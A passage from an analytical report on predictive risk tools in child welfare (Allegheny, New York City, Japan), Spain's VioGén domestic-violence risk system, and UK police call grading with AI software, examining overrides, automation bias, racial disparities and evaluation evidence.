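Before the tool, screeners could search these records themselves. The county says they sent nearly half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. It uses these figures as evidence of poor decisions, but teams in the Colorado trial made better decisions without investigating more high-scoring children, so disagreeing with the score is not necessarily a mistake.

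#### What the threshold requires

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a threshold for "mandatory screen-in" at the highest scores, but in practice a visit was never strictly mandatory. According to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the flag set a default, which staff followed in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. An earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues put overrides at about a quarter. On either figure, staff departed from the default often enough that their discretion was more than a formality.

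By 2024, the county had defaults at both ends of the scale. If the score is between 18 and 20 and at least one child in the home is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects screen-in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software shows "low-risk protocol" and selects screen-out. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and no default applies. A supervisor can override either default. Investigators never see the score.

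With a score of 19, the six-year-old with the bruise would get a visit unless a supervisor cancelled it. A score of 8 would leave the decision open because of his age. If he were eight and had no younger siblings, a score of 8 would close the report unless the supervisor intervened. Reports can close by default at up to 12 of the 20 score levels, so the county relies on supervisors to notice when the caller's account matters more than the family's history.

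Hiding the number at both ends of the scale also keeps information from screeners. A screener who sees "high-risk protocol" cannot tell an 18 from a 20, although in Colorado the chance of removal rose steeply near the top of the scale. The county has considered showing several scores for different outcomes, which would give staff more information to consider.

#### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year, a software fault caused screeners to see some incorrect scores, which made it possible to test how closely they followed the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the screeners' decisions with both the incorrect scores and the ones they should have seen. The decisions matched the correct scores more closely.

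Screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could look at the underlying records. If the software gave a low score to a family with several recent investigations, the screener could see those investigations in the file. The study is reassuring because the screeners were doing their normal work and did not know that anyone would test them. But it describes a pattern across many cases, and some wrong scores may still have changed a decision. De-Arteaga and her colleagues also found that decisions aligned more closely with the risk of removal in the tool's first year than in the year before, so staff were not ignoring the scores.

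#### How screeners reason about a score

Kawakami and colleagues watched Allegheny's screeners at work and interviewed them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services review reports that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was happening in the family and why, and then decided whether to rely on the score. For example, a screener might discount a high score that came mainly from a parent's old problems if the caller was describing an unrelated dispute.

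That is difficult without knowing where the score comes from. The screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much weight each item had. Some ran it again with slightly different data to see what changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. The social workers in Colorado did know what information the tool used, though they got no explanation of individual scores. Grimon and Mills think this knowledge may have been important to their results. An agency can easily provide it, and Allegheny plans a training module on how the algorithm works.

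Some of the screeners in Allegheny also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They felt that nobody took their feedback seriously. The defaults could make this worse if overriding the score takes more effort than accepting it. The county plans to tell screeners which of their overrides improve decisions. To judge overrides fairly, it would need to use an outcome other than removal, because removal is what the score predicts.

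#### Did the tool reduce racial disparities?

The county says it did, while some researchers say staff had to correct the tool's bias. Both could be right, because they make different comparisons.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using reports the tool did not score to estimate what would have happened without it. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among families the county investigated, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. The estimates assume that, without the tool, the gaps would have changed by the same amount in scored and unscored reports. Two of the three researchers also lead the research programme behind these tools.

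Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool alone would have made. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the research as showing that decisions based on the tool alone were racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. The paper calls this ironic because the county introduced the tool partly to reduce subjective judgement by staff.

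Staff with the tool could therefore have treated Black and white families more equally than staff without it or the tool alone. The Colorado estimates for screen-in rates show the same pattern. If this is right, making overrides harder could bring back some of the disparity that the county credits the tool with removing.

#### Whether children are safer

It is much less clear whether Allegheny's tool has made children safer. The official evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what officials and callers do. The Colorado trial found less harm in hospital records but no clear fall in new reports, so an evaluation based on new reports could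 easily miss a real improvement.

Findings also differ on what happened after an investigation began. Rittenhouse and her colleagues found that the county opened a case for more of the families it investigated. In a later study, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that case openings fell 20% among the reports the tool scored, but fell by a similar amount among more serious reports it did not score, so something other than the tool may have caused both declines. In 2024, the county still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

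Local people have objections that such an evaluation would not resolve. Stapleton and colleagues held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Many thought that predictive tools extend the surveillance of families and repeat existing racism, and that the money would do more good going directly to families. The county replies that these concerns do not appear justified, and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the claim that the tool widened disparities, but it does not address whether the county should investigate so many families or whether cash would protect children better. The US Justice Department has also looked into possible civil-rights violations, according to a 2023 Associated Press report cited in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

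The usual alternative to a statistical model is a paper-style checklist, but the model may well predict better. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children whom a model ranked highest with an equally large group identified by a standard checklist. About 75% of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50% of the checklist group. Yet The Markup reports that the state dropped its own project after a three-year pilot, when an official report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. Los Angeles County tested a different system, found no increase in racial bias and decided in 2024 to keep it.

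### New York City: choosing investigations for a second look

New York's Administration for Children's Services uses a score after an investigation has started. The agency carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them. Since May 2018, the unit has reviewed the cases that a model scores highest. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months.

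According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. A reviewer therefore cannot defer to a high score, though she knows that her unit reviews high-risk cases. The design also prevents staff from weighing the score against the caller's account, a practice that seems to have helped teams in Colorado.

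The city says the tool does not support decisions about services or interventions, apart from choosing cases for review. That is true in a narrow sense, but The Markup found that a senior specialist may respond to a review by directing investigators to interview relatives, contact people who know the family, refer the parents to services or consult the agency's lawyers. An extra interview with a child's teacher can matter a good deal to a mother who fears losing her child. The agency does not tell families or their lawyers that the algorithm selected their case, so they cannot challenge the selection.

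The model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's mental health, according to an internal audit that The Markup obtained. It did not use race directly, but according to the audit, geography could act as a partial proxy and the training data probably contained "implicit and systemic biases". Black families in the city are seven times as likely as white families to be reported to the agency. The model's predictions of severe harm are more likely to be wrong than right, according to the audit, because such harm is rare. The model still predicted harm better than the agency's old selection rules, such as choosing cases with a baby under one or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol.

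The agency retrained the model in 2025 because policies and practices had changed. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) had described a model trained on investigations that closed between April 2014 and April 2016 and tested on those from the following year. The new model uses about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022, but its test cases come from the same years as its training cases. This test is weaker for an agency worried about change over time because it does not show how well the model predicts later cases. The agency also extended the model to families in its CARES programme, which offers assessment and support instead of an ordinary investigation.

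The same agency has begun to use predictions to plan help for families. Since February 2025, another model has ranked families who have received preventive services for about 100 days by their risk of a future confirmed report. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which planning conferences a specialist should attend. At the conference, the specialist can discuss changes to the services with the family. A separate model, in use since 2023, makes a prediction closely related to the help on offer. It estimates which families are likely to apply for a homeless shelter, to help allocate 100 housing vouchers. A service provider then meets the family to assess its housing needs before offering a voucher.

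The agency has never studied whether its quality reviews change the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed. A spokesperson told The Markup that designing such an experiment was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because the agency already leaves about 47,000 investigations a year unreviewed, and many of those just below the cut-off must be very similar to those just above it. Without adding any reviews, it could review the 2,500 cases with the highest scores as usual and choose the remaining 500 at random from the next 1,000. It might take years to detect an effect on severe abuse, but the agency would learn much sooner whether a review leads to more interviews, more services or more removals.

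## Risk levels that set protection measures by default

Supervisors in Allegheny County can cancel a visit that the software has selected. Spanish police have less freedom to override VioGén, a national system for cases in which a man has attacked or threatened his current or former partner. The software gives each case a risk level, which officers may raise but not lower, and the police must carry out the protection measures for that level.

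The interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, following a 2004 law on violence against women. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current protocol.

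### From a police interview to a risk level

Suppose a woman goes to a police station because her former partner has threatened her with a knife. Before she leaves, an officer must complete a form about her case. In recent years the form has had 35 questions, such as whether he used a weapon, whether the abuse has escalated in the last six months and whether she has told him she wants to end the relationship. The officer answers each with yes, no or not known, and should check her account against witnesses, documents and police records. Officers can redo the form for up to 72 hours as they learn more, and only the final version goes to the court.

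The software then adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Here x is 1 if a risk factor is present and 0 if it is not, and w is the weight of that factor. Signs of jealousy or suicidal behaviour in the man count for more than most other answers. Fixed cut-offs turn the score into a risk level. The ministry has not published the weights or the cut-offs, so the numbers below are invented. If the knife counts for 3 points, the escalation for 2 and his recent job loss for 1, the woman scores 6 points. If the medium level starts at 6, her risk level is medium. If the officer had marked the escalation as "not known" and that answer had added no points, she would have scored 4 and her risk level would have been low.

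*Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) describes a second calculation, in use since 2019, that estimates whether the risk of a lethal attack is low or high. If it is high, the software raises the first result by one level before the officer sees it and marks the case as one "of special relevance" for the judge and prosecutor. The psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that after this change the number of extreme-risk cases rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020).

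VioGén does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as new cases come in. In a 2017 study, López Ossorio's team reported an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 for the system, where random guessing would give 0.5. That result is useful, but it comes from the system's own developers and predates the lethality calculation.

### What each level requires

| Level | Next reassessment, if nothing new happens | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Share |
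|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Within 72 hours | 23 | 0.02% |
| High | Within 7 days | 988 | 0.9% |
| Medium | Within 30 days | 14,753 | 14.1% |
| Low | Within 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force, otherwise 90 | 89,006 | 85.0% |

The deadlines come from the 2025 protocol, and the case numbers come from Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). At the extreme level, a woman gets police protection 24 hours a day. At the high level, officers may escort her, patrol near her home and monitor the man's movements. At the low level, she mostly gets follow-up calls.

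Police can adapt the measures to the case and add others, but they may not leave out any that the risk level requires. If a unit lacks the staff to carry them out, its officers must record the problem in the system and tell someone who can assign more staff. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

The risk level also affects how long the police stay involved. A medium or higher level normally keeps a case active. Police can close a low-level case if no court measures are in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. Before closing it, they must contact the woman at least once and reassess her risk after the court's decision.

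The court's decision may depend on the risk level, because the judge receives VioGén's report. A low level can contribute to a judge refusing a restraining order, and without an order the police reassess the woman less often and can close her case sooner. But judges can disagree with the level. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest levels and sometimes sees no danger to women at medium or high levels.

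### Why officers can only raise the level

An officer may raise the level if she has noticed something the form does not cover, such as the man waiting outside the station. If she thinks the level is too high, she must still apply it until a reassessment produces a lower one.

The rule makes sense if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out to be safe. It also prevents a tired or sceptical officer from lowering a case's risk level. But staff time is limited, and an escort for a woman who does not need one is unavailable to someone else. In Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive each day, the commander Francisco Javier Curto told the New York Times that protecting every victim would be impossible. The short deadlines at the top levels limit how long unneeded protection lasts, since a woman wrongly rated extreme should have a new assessment within three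 days.

### What VioGén 2 changed

The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. It abolished the lowest of the five levels, "not observed", which English-language reports usually call "negligible". That level was supposed to mean a risk no greater than in the general population, but some women given this rating later suffered serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk faced by the average woman who has reported violence.

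The new label may have changed little in practice. Under the old protocol, police had to reassess active cases at the "not observed" level within 90 days, and the same deadline now applies to low-level cases without court measures. The proportion of women near the bottom of the scale also hardly changed. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were in the group facing little risk in November 2024. In October 2025, 85% were rated low. If police met their deadlines, they had by then reassessed nearly every case under the new rules.

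Other changes may matter more. Officers have to enter more information about each woman, and agencies can share data more easily. For medium and higher risk levels, the first reassessment must take place within 15 days of the initial assessment. Police also have to tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a record. Before this requirement, only 35% of the women interviewed for an outside audit knew their score, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology.

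Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, regards VioGén 2 as an attempt to give officers more room for their own judgement. Officers may have better information, but their formal power over the risk level has not changed. Under the 2019 protocol, as now, they could raise the level but not lower it, and the protection measures were mandatory.

### Do officers accept the level without checking?

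Almost every critical account of VioGén reports that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas (2024) credits the figure to Jorge Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid. He had inside knowledge, since *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (Zurita Bayona, 2013) lists his employer as the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the part of the interior ministry that runs VioGén.

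Some later accounts omit the figure's date. Sanz Gallardo presents it as a result of the Eticas audit, which makes it seem newer and more independent than it is. Officials gave the New York Times a figure of about 95% in 2024, but they may have been repeating the old one. Nobody seems to have published a rate for VioGén 2.

Suppose two police forces each assess 1,000 cases, and the agreement rate is still 95% in both. In the first, officers read every assessment carefully and raise the risk level in the 50 cases where the form missed something important. In the second, officers barely look at the screen and raise the level in 50 cases because the victim cried. Only the second force has a problem with automation bias. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the overrides were good ones and whether a careful officer would have raised the level in any of the other 950 cases.

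The rate is also inflated because officers can only raise a level, so one who thinks it is too high is recorded as agreeing. Some disagreement may never appear as an override. Officers can redo the form before it goes to court, so one who is unhappy with a low level can question a neighbour and change a "not known" to a "yes". If the software then raises the level to medium, she has changed the outcome but is recorded as accepting the automatic result.

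Later violence is a poor test of whether officers were right to override the risk level, because the extra patrols may prevent the attacks that would have proved them right. A better test would be to have experienced officers reassess a random sample of files without seeing the level. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI affects human decisions, similarly suggests that officers routinely record their own decision before they see the computer's.

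Officers may still be accepting VioGén's risk levels too readily. Morondo Taramundi reports that in 2018 a coalition of Spanish women's organisations complained that officers generally left wrong levels unchanged. Raising a level also creates work for a unit that may already be overstretched, while accepting a low one requires no further action. In Allegheny, where overriding the screen-in default meant cancelling a visit, staff followed the default in only 61% of cases. The 95% figure is therefore a good reason to investigate how Spanish officers use VioGén, but it does not show that they accept its levels without thinking.

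### What 55 of 98 killings show

New York Times reporters found, in an investigation reprinted by The Star, that current or former partners had killed 990 women in Spain since 2007, including 247 who had previously had a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose the risk levels of the 247, so the reporters used reports that a judicial agency published in most years from 2010 to 2022. Those reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, of whom 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

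Some later accounts misstate this figure. Sanz Gallardo gives it as 55 of 247, or 22%, but the risk levels of the other 149 women are unknown. The 98 women whose levels are known are not a random sample of the 247, so the true proportion could be higher or lower than 56%.

The figure seems to show that VioGén does worse than a coin toss. But most women are at the bottom of the scale, so one would expect many of the deaths there even if the levels worked fairly well. Let q be the share of all women rated negligible or low, and d the share of deaths in that group. The death rate above that group, divided by the rate within it, is

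[(1 − d) / (1 − q)] ÷ (d / q)

If 80% of women were rated below medium risk and 56% of the deaths occurred in that group, women rated medium or higher would be about 3.1 times as likely to be killed as women rated lower, since (0.44 / 0.20) ÷ (0.56 / 0.80) ≈ 3.1.

The real shares give a somewhat larger difference.

| Share of women rated negligible or low | Source of the share | Death rate above that group, relative to the rate within it |
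|---|---|---|
| 56% | Break-even point | 1.0 |
| 80% | Hypothetical | 3.1 |
| 83% | Active cases, 2024 | 3.8 |
| 85% | Active cases, October 2025 | 4.4 |

Martinez, Garcia and colleagues make the same point in a research poster. Most of the murdered women who had reported their partner were at the lower risk levels, but killings were proportionally more common at the higher ones. The levels may separate women by risk even better than these ratios suggest, because women at the higher levels also got more protection, which may have prevented some killings.

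The ratios are rough, because they compare killings from 2010 to 2022 with a later snapshot of active cases. The levels in a snapshot also differ from those women get when they first report. Isabel Espejo, head of the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén rates nine or ten women there as extreme every month. Yet on 31 October 2025 the whole province had no active case at that level, presumably because police reassess extreme cases quickly. Calculating the ratio properly would require the ministry to publish first assessments by level and the number of later killings at each. The conclusion is unlikely to reverse, though, since that would require fewer than 56% of women to have been at the bottom of the scale.

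The ministry has its own objections to the figure of 55 out of 98. Some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and others were committed by a different partner from the one the police had assessed. Both are fair criticisms of the figure as a test of the software, but the first is less convincing as a defence of the whole system, which is supposed to reassess women for as long as their cases are active.

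#### Could a lower threshold have prevented the deaths?

Even a ranking that works reasonably well leaves the police with a very difficult choice. Martinez and colleagues estimate that about 16 of the women killed each year are in VioGén. If 56% of them are at the bottom of the scale, nine women are killed each year among roughly 89,000 active low-level cases, or about one in 10,000. The other seven are among the 15,764 cases at medium or above, or about one in 2,250. Police cannot know in advance which women in the low-level cases will be killed, and they cannot guard all 89,000 around the clock.

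Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén since its early years, therefore thinks it should be judged on repeat assaults instead of homicides. That seems statistically reasonable, but it doesn't make the word "low" any more accurate. According to the ministry, 14% of women at the low level and 8% at the negligible level reported being harmed again. A woman told that her risk is low would probably not guess that it is about one in seven. Improving what the police do at the low level might be the more useful reform, since a well-timed visit costs much less than an escort.

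The effect of the measures is also uncertain. The government says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. López Ossorio told the BBC he has no doubt that police protection substantially lowers the chance of further violence. But the law, the courts and public attitudes all changed over the same period, and there was no comparison group. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville who has called VioGén one of the best tools of its kind, still considers its effectiveness unclear.

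### How dangerous cases get a low level

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack at their home near Madrid. She told the police that he had regularly punched and kicked her. A police report says she was tired during questioning and eager to get home. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. A court released her husband the next day, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had never interviewed them. She had obtained a restraining order, which her family said he largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low.

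If that account is right, the score was treated as a substitute for the facts of the case. New threats and a breached order call for a fresh assessment, whatever the previous risk level. The 2025 protocol requires police to complete the initial form again after any new complaint or breach.

Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, was assigned low risk levels several times because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. A better interview could have helped her more than a better formula. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and victims' groups want psychologists or other trained specialists to ask the questions.

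A low risk level can also influence a judge. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated the risk as negligible. The judge refused a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

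A medium risk level did not give Lina enough protection. The BBC reports her death in *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. She went to the police in Benalmádena in January 2025 because her former partner was threatening her, but a court refused her a restraining order. She had wanted to change the locks. Three weeks after she went to the police, he allegedly let himself into her flat with his own key, and she died in a fire there. Police were supposed to follow up within 30 days. The new protocol's 15-day limit would have required a reassessment before she died, but this could have helped her only if it had changed her protection.

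Police officers who defend VioGén do not claim that it always works. Espejo accepts that something went wrong in Lina's assessment, but says only the killer is guilty. Pueyo argues that the system helps when a young, inexperienced officer sees a victim late at night. Before VioGén, protection depended much more on who was on duty.

Critics find it hard to test such claims because the ministry has not allowed an independent audit. In 2018 Eticas offered to carry out a confidential one for free, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas then used interviews and public data to study how the system behaves, and claims that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle. López Ossorio dismisses the audit because Eticas did not have VioGén's data. The protocol's fixed cut-offs rule out a daily quota, but the ministry could have considered staff numbers when it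 set them. It could settle the question by publishing its reasons for the cut-offs. López Ossorio fears that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system, though auditors could study the weights and cut-offs without seeing any names.

### Japan: a percentage with no fixed response

VioGén at least makes clear what a level requires. In Mie prefecture, Japan, an algorithm gave a figure of 39% for a child. Staff at the child consultation centre, the local agency that can take children into temporary custody, left the child at home, and the child later died, in 2023. Many people took the figure to mean a 39% chance that the child was in danger, but according to one press account, it was the share of similar past cases in which staff had taken the child into custody.

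Suppose the centre had dealt with 100 similar cases and taken 39 of the children into custody. The figure would be 39% whether none of the other 61 children came to harm or 20 did. If staff had been too cautious about using custody in the past, the software would show too low a percentage for the next case.

A figure below 50% also looks like advice to leave the child at home, even if nobody has set 50% as a threshold. If custody had prevented a death in even a small fraction of such cases, 39% could be a strong reason to act. The centre needed to know what the number measured and what to do in response, such as visiting the child immediately.

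Japan's national government was also developing a tool to help decide on custody, but shelved it in 2025 after a test in which about 60% of the tool's decisions were errors. According to press reports, child-protection staff identified the errors by reviewing the tool's scores. The error rate therefore measures how often the tool disagreed with experienced staff, who may sometimes have been wrong, and not how often it failed to predict harm. Disagreement on that scale was still a good reason to stop, because staff would either ignore a tool they distrust in most cases or feel pushed into decisions they think are dangerous.

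The contrast with Spain's 95% agreement rate is partly due to who checked the scores and when. The Japanese reviewers' task was to look for errors before anyone relied on the scores. A Spanish officer has to notice a mistake during a shift, with the victim waiting and more reports coming in. An agency that wants a reliable estimate of a tool's errors should have reviewers look for them before it introduces the tool, and repeat the review afterwards.

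The government still plans to use AI in this field. The Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026), dated 22 January, invites bids to put "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for child consultation centres in the government's cloud. The contract also covers a new version of the system for sharing information about children in need of protection, and runs until the end of March 2027. The tools might include a revised custody score, but they might instead do something quite different, such as transcribing interviews, so the notice is not evidence of a decision to bring the score back.

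### Hello Baby: a score that sets an offer

Allegheny County uses a score more gently in Hello Baby, a programme for families with newborns. The score sets the level of help the county offers, with more intensive support for families at higher estimated risk. Families may decline the help.

A fixed link between score and response is easier to defend here, because a family whose score is too high can turn the offer down. As in Spain, a score that is too low is more serious, because the family may never hear about support that would have helped. The county can reduce that harm by letting parents or nurses ask for a higher level whatever the score.

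Spanish women can also refuse protection, within limits. If a woman clearly and repeatedly gives up her protection and no court measures are in force, police can close a low or medium case after trying to find out why she refused. At the high and extreme levels, her refusal alone is not enough to close the case. This distinction is sensible because the man she needs protection from may have told her to refuse it.

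A parent who declines Hello Baby may simply worry that the county also runs the child-protection hotline. The offer is meaningfully voluntary only if refusing it cannot count against her when someone later reports the family.

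## Emergency and non-emergency calls: who is sent

A call handler on an emergency line has a few minutes and often only one person's account, whereas a Spanish officer can revise a VioGén form for up to 72 hours. If a man rings the police because he can hear shouting and banging from the flat upstairs, it might be a loud party, a man beating his girlfriend, or someone alone in a mental-health crisis. The call handler has to judge how urgent the call is, and then somebody has to choose who goes.

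Software can now help with most of this work. It transcribes the call, searches police records and suggests a priority, and on some non-emergency lines it answers the phone. There is much less evidence on whether the software helps the right person arrive in time.

### How British police grade a call

Many British forces use the THRIVE framework, which stands for threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement. For the noise upstairs, the call handler would ask whether anyone has threatened violence, what injury or damage has occurred or could occur, and how likely it is. She would also consider whether evidence might disappear and whether anyone in the flat is unable to protect themselves. Engagement, the vaguest of the six, means building a good relationship with the people involved.

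THRIVE guides the call handler's judgement without the points and cut-offs that VioGén uses. The handler writes down her assessment and chooses a grade. The table shows the grades in West Midlands Police's *Responding to the Public Policy*, which took effect in February 2026.

| Grade | When it applies | Officers should arrive | Reviews while the caller waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Danger to life, violence or a serious crime happening now | Within 15 minutes | Continuous |
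| Priority | Someone needs protection or evidence may be lost, but there is no immediate risk of serious injury | Within 60 minutes | After 1, 2 and 4 hours |
| Response within 24 hours | An officer must attend, but there is no urgent risk | Within 24 hours | After 8, 12 and 20 hours |
| Scheduled appointment | Any risk is manageable until the appointment | At an agreed time | Every shift, and after 24 and 48 hours |
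| Contact resolution | Nobody needs to attend | Not applicable | None set |

In an emergency, a dispatcher should assign a car within two and a half minutes of the call handler creating the incident, and within four at the latest. The officers then have two minutes to set off. If everyone takes the maximum time, nine minutes remain for the drive.

A call handler who is unsure of the grade can ask more questions or consult a supervisor, unless this would hold up an urgent response. She can also postpone the THRIVE assessment if writing it would delay help. So in an emergency, the main check on her judgement is the dispatcher, who decides which unit to send and may have only seconds to look at the log.

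There is more time to check lower-graded calls, but a mistake in grading them can also last longer. If a man reports noise upstairs and the call handler decides it can wait until tomorrow, the first scheduled review is eight hours away. A priority call is first reviewed after an hour, when officers should already be there. New information can prompt an earlier change. If the man rings back to say that a woman is screaming, the call handler has to reassess the risk, which the force calls a "Re-THRIVE", and can raise the call to an emergency.

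The force also has a default to guard against grades that are too low. Unless they learn otherwise, staff must treat some callers as vulnerable, including children, victims of domestic abuse and repeat victims of the same offender. A supervisor then takes responsibility for the incident until someone arrives. These measures only help if the call handler recognises the kind of incident, and a neighbour's noise complaint may give little reason to suspect domestic abuse.

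#### A simpler form, without AI

THRIVE can be hard to use under pressure. In South Wales, staff lacked confidence in it even after extensive training. The College of Policing's *Improving call management* reports that the force considered scripts for call handlers but feared that a rigid process would make them less curious and sympathetic. The force instead adapted an FBI format called SAR (summary, assessment and response). Call handlers write a short summary at the top of the log, with the relevant parts of THRIVE and their reason for the grade.

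*An evaluation of the summary, assessment, response (SAR) call handling risk assessment* (Traynor, 2024) compared staff who used the new format with a control group. Staff using the format spent 1 minute 26 seconds less on each call on average, including paperwork. Emergency deployment was 15 seconds faster and non-emergency deployment was more than five minutes faster. The first pilot, which started with only six call handlers, had suggested a much larger time saving. Their emergency calls fell by seven minutes, compared with a fall of 3 minutes 45 seconds for other staff.

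Grade changes also fell by 4%. This may not be an improvement, because the figure counts both upgrades and downgrades and leaves out wrong grades that nobody notices. Traynor recommends a more rigorous analysis of the raw data. The evaluation still gives vendors of AI tools a baseline to beat, because a better form and some training may save well over a minute per call.

### What Untrite's software adds

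Humberside Police, in north-east England, began using software from the start-up Untrite in early 2023, at first only for domestic-abuse calls. The software transcribes each call and records the important details. According to UKAuthority's *Humberside Police tests AI for domestic abuse calls*, it also checks whether a named suspect has a warning marker for violence or firearms, and can draw on the Police National Computer. The Police Digital Service, which helped fund the project, later reported that the force was extending the trial to all emergency and non-emergency calls.

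If a man calls about a noisy upstairs neighbour who has a firearms marker, a search could show the marker to the call handler while she is still asking about the noise. She could then warn the officers before they knock. The search gives her information but does not recommend a response.

But the software also scores calls. *Police use of AI in probes, call screens expands despite concerns*, a digest from the American criminal-justice association NCJA, reports that Untrite told the BBC the software rates each call low, medium or high from its transcript and audio. A high score means an officer must be at the scene within five or ten minutes. That is faster than West Midlands Police's emergency standard, so a high score is at least a strong recommendation.

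The Police Digital Service calls the software a "safety net" for call handlers. Whether it works as one depends partly on when they see the score. A call handler who has already chosen "priority" and then sees "high" has a reason to reconsider. If "low" appears while the caller is still talking, the call handler may stop asking questions too soon. Using audio could also cause errors, for example if a woman speaks calmly because the man who hit her is in the room.

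Untrite says the trial suggests that its software could save operators nearly a third of their time. An independent evaluation should be able to check this, and there has been at least one attempt. A government procurement notice, Find Tender's *Comprehensive evaluation conducted by the University of Sussex* (2025), records a contract worth £13,662 to evaluate Humberside's AI for call handlers between 12 November 2025 and 31 January 2026. The notice does not name Untrite, and no results seem to be public. In a study of that size, evaluators could interview staff and check some transcripts, but they could hardly establish whether callers were any safer.

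A more useful trial would test the score separately from the rest of the software. Humberside could keep the transcription and record searches on for every shift, but hide the score on randomly chosen shifts. If call handlers did just as well without it, the force could keep the time savings and drop the part most likely to cause automation bias.

Outsiders would struggle to find out even which systems Humberside Police uses. The force refused a freedom-of-information request, saying that it had a number of systems that might count as data-driven and contain risk assessments, and that collecting the details would take far more than the 18 hours the law allows.

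#### The new national centre

In June 2026, the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for testing and spreading AI tools in policing, with £75 million over three years. According to the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the centre will publish a register of the tools forces use, with a first version due by autumn, and AI models will undergo independent tests for accuracy and bias.

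The centre's main priorities for its first year include digital evidence, deepfakes and stolen goods, but not call grading. But the government is also spending £16.5 million on contact between the police and the public, including software that transcribes calls and routes non-emergency ones. Researchers at Northumbria University who mapped the use of AI in criminal justice want independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition. That evaluation could usefully start with call software, which the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk when it prioritises emergency calls.

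The tests will need to cover more than transcription accuracy. A word-perfect transcript can still lead to the wrong grade, because the important fact may be a scream in the background or a question the caller didn't answer.

### When software answers the phone

British police receive 20 million calls a year on 101, their non-emergency number. About four million of these concern matters for other bodies, such as the local council or the health service. In August 2026, after pilots in 15 forces, the government announced a system to redirect these calls before they join the queue. The caller explains the problem, and an AI model matches it to a list of likely reasons. The caller then hears the system's interpretation and must accept or reject it. For broad categories, the system asks extra safety questions, and it passes any doubtful call to the police. Callers can always ask to speak to a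 person.

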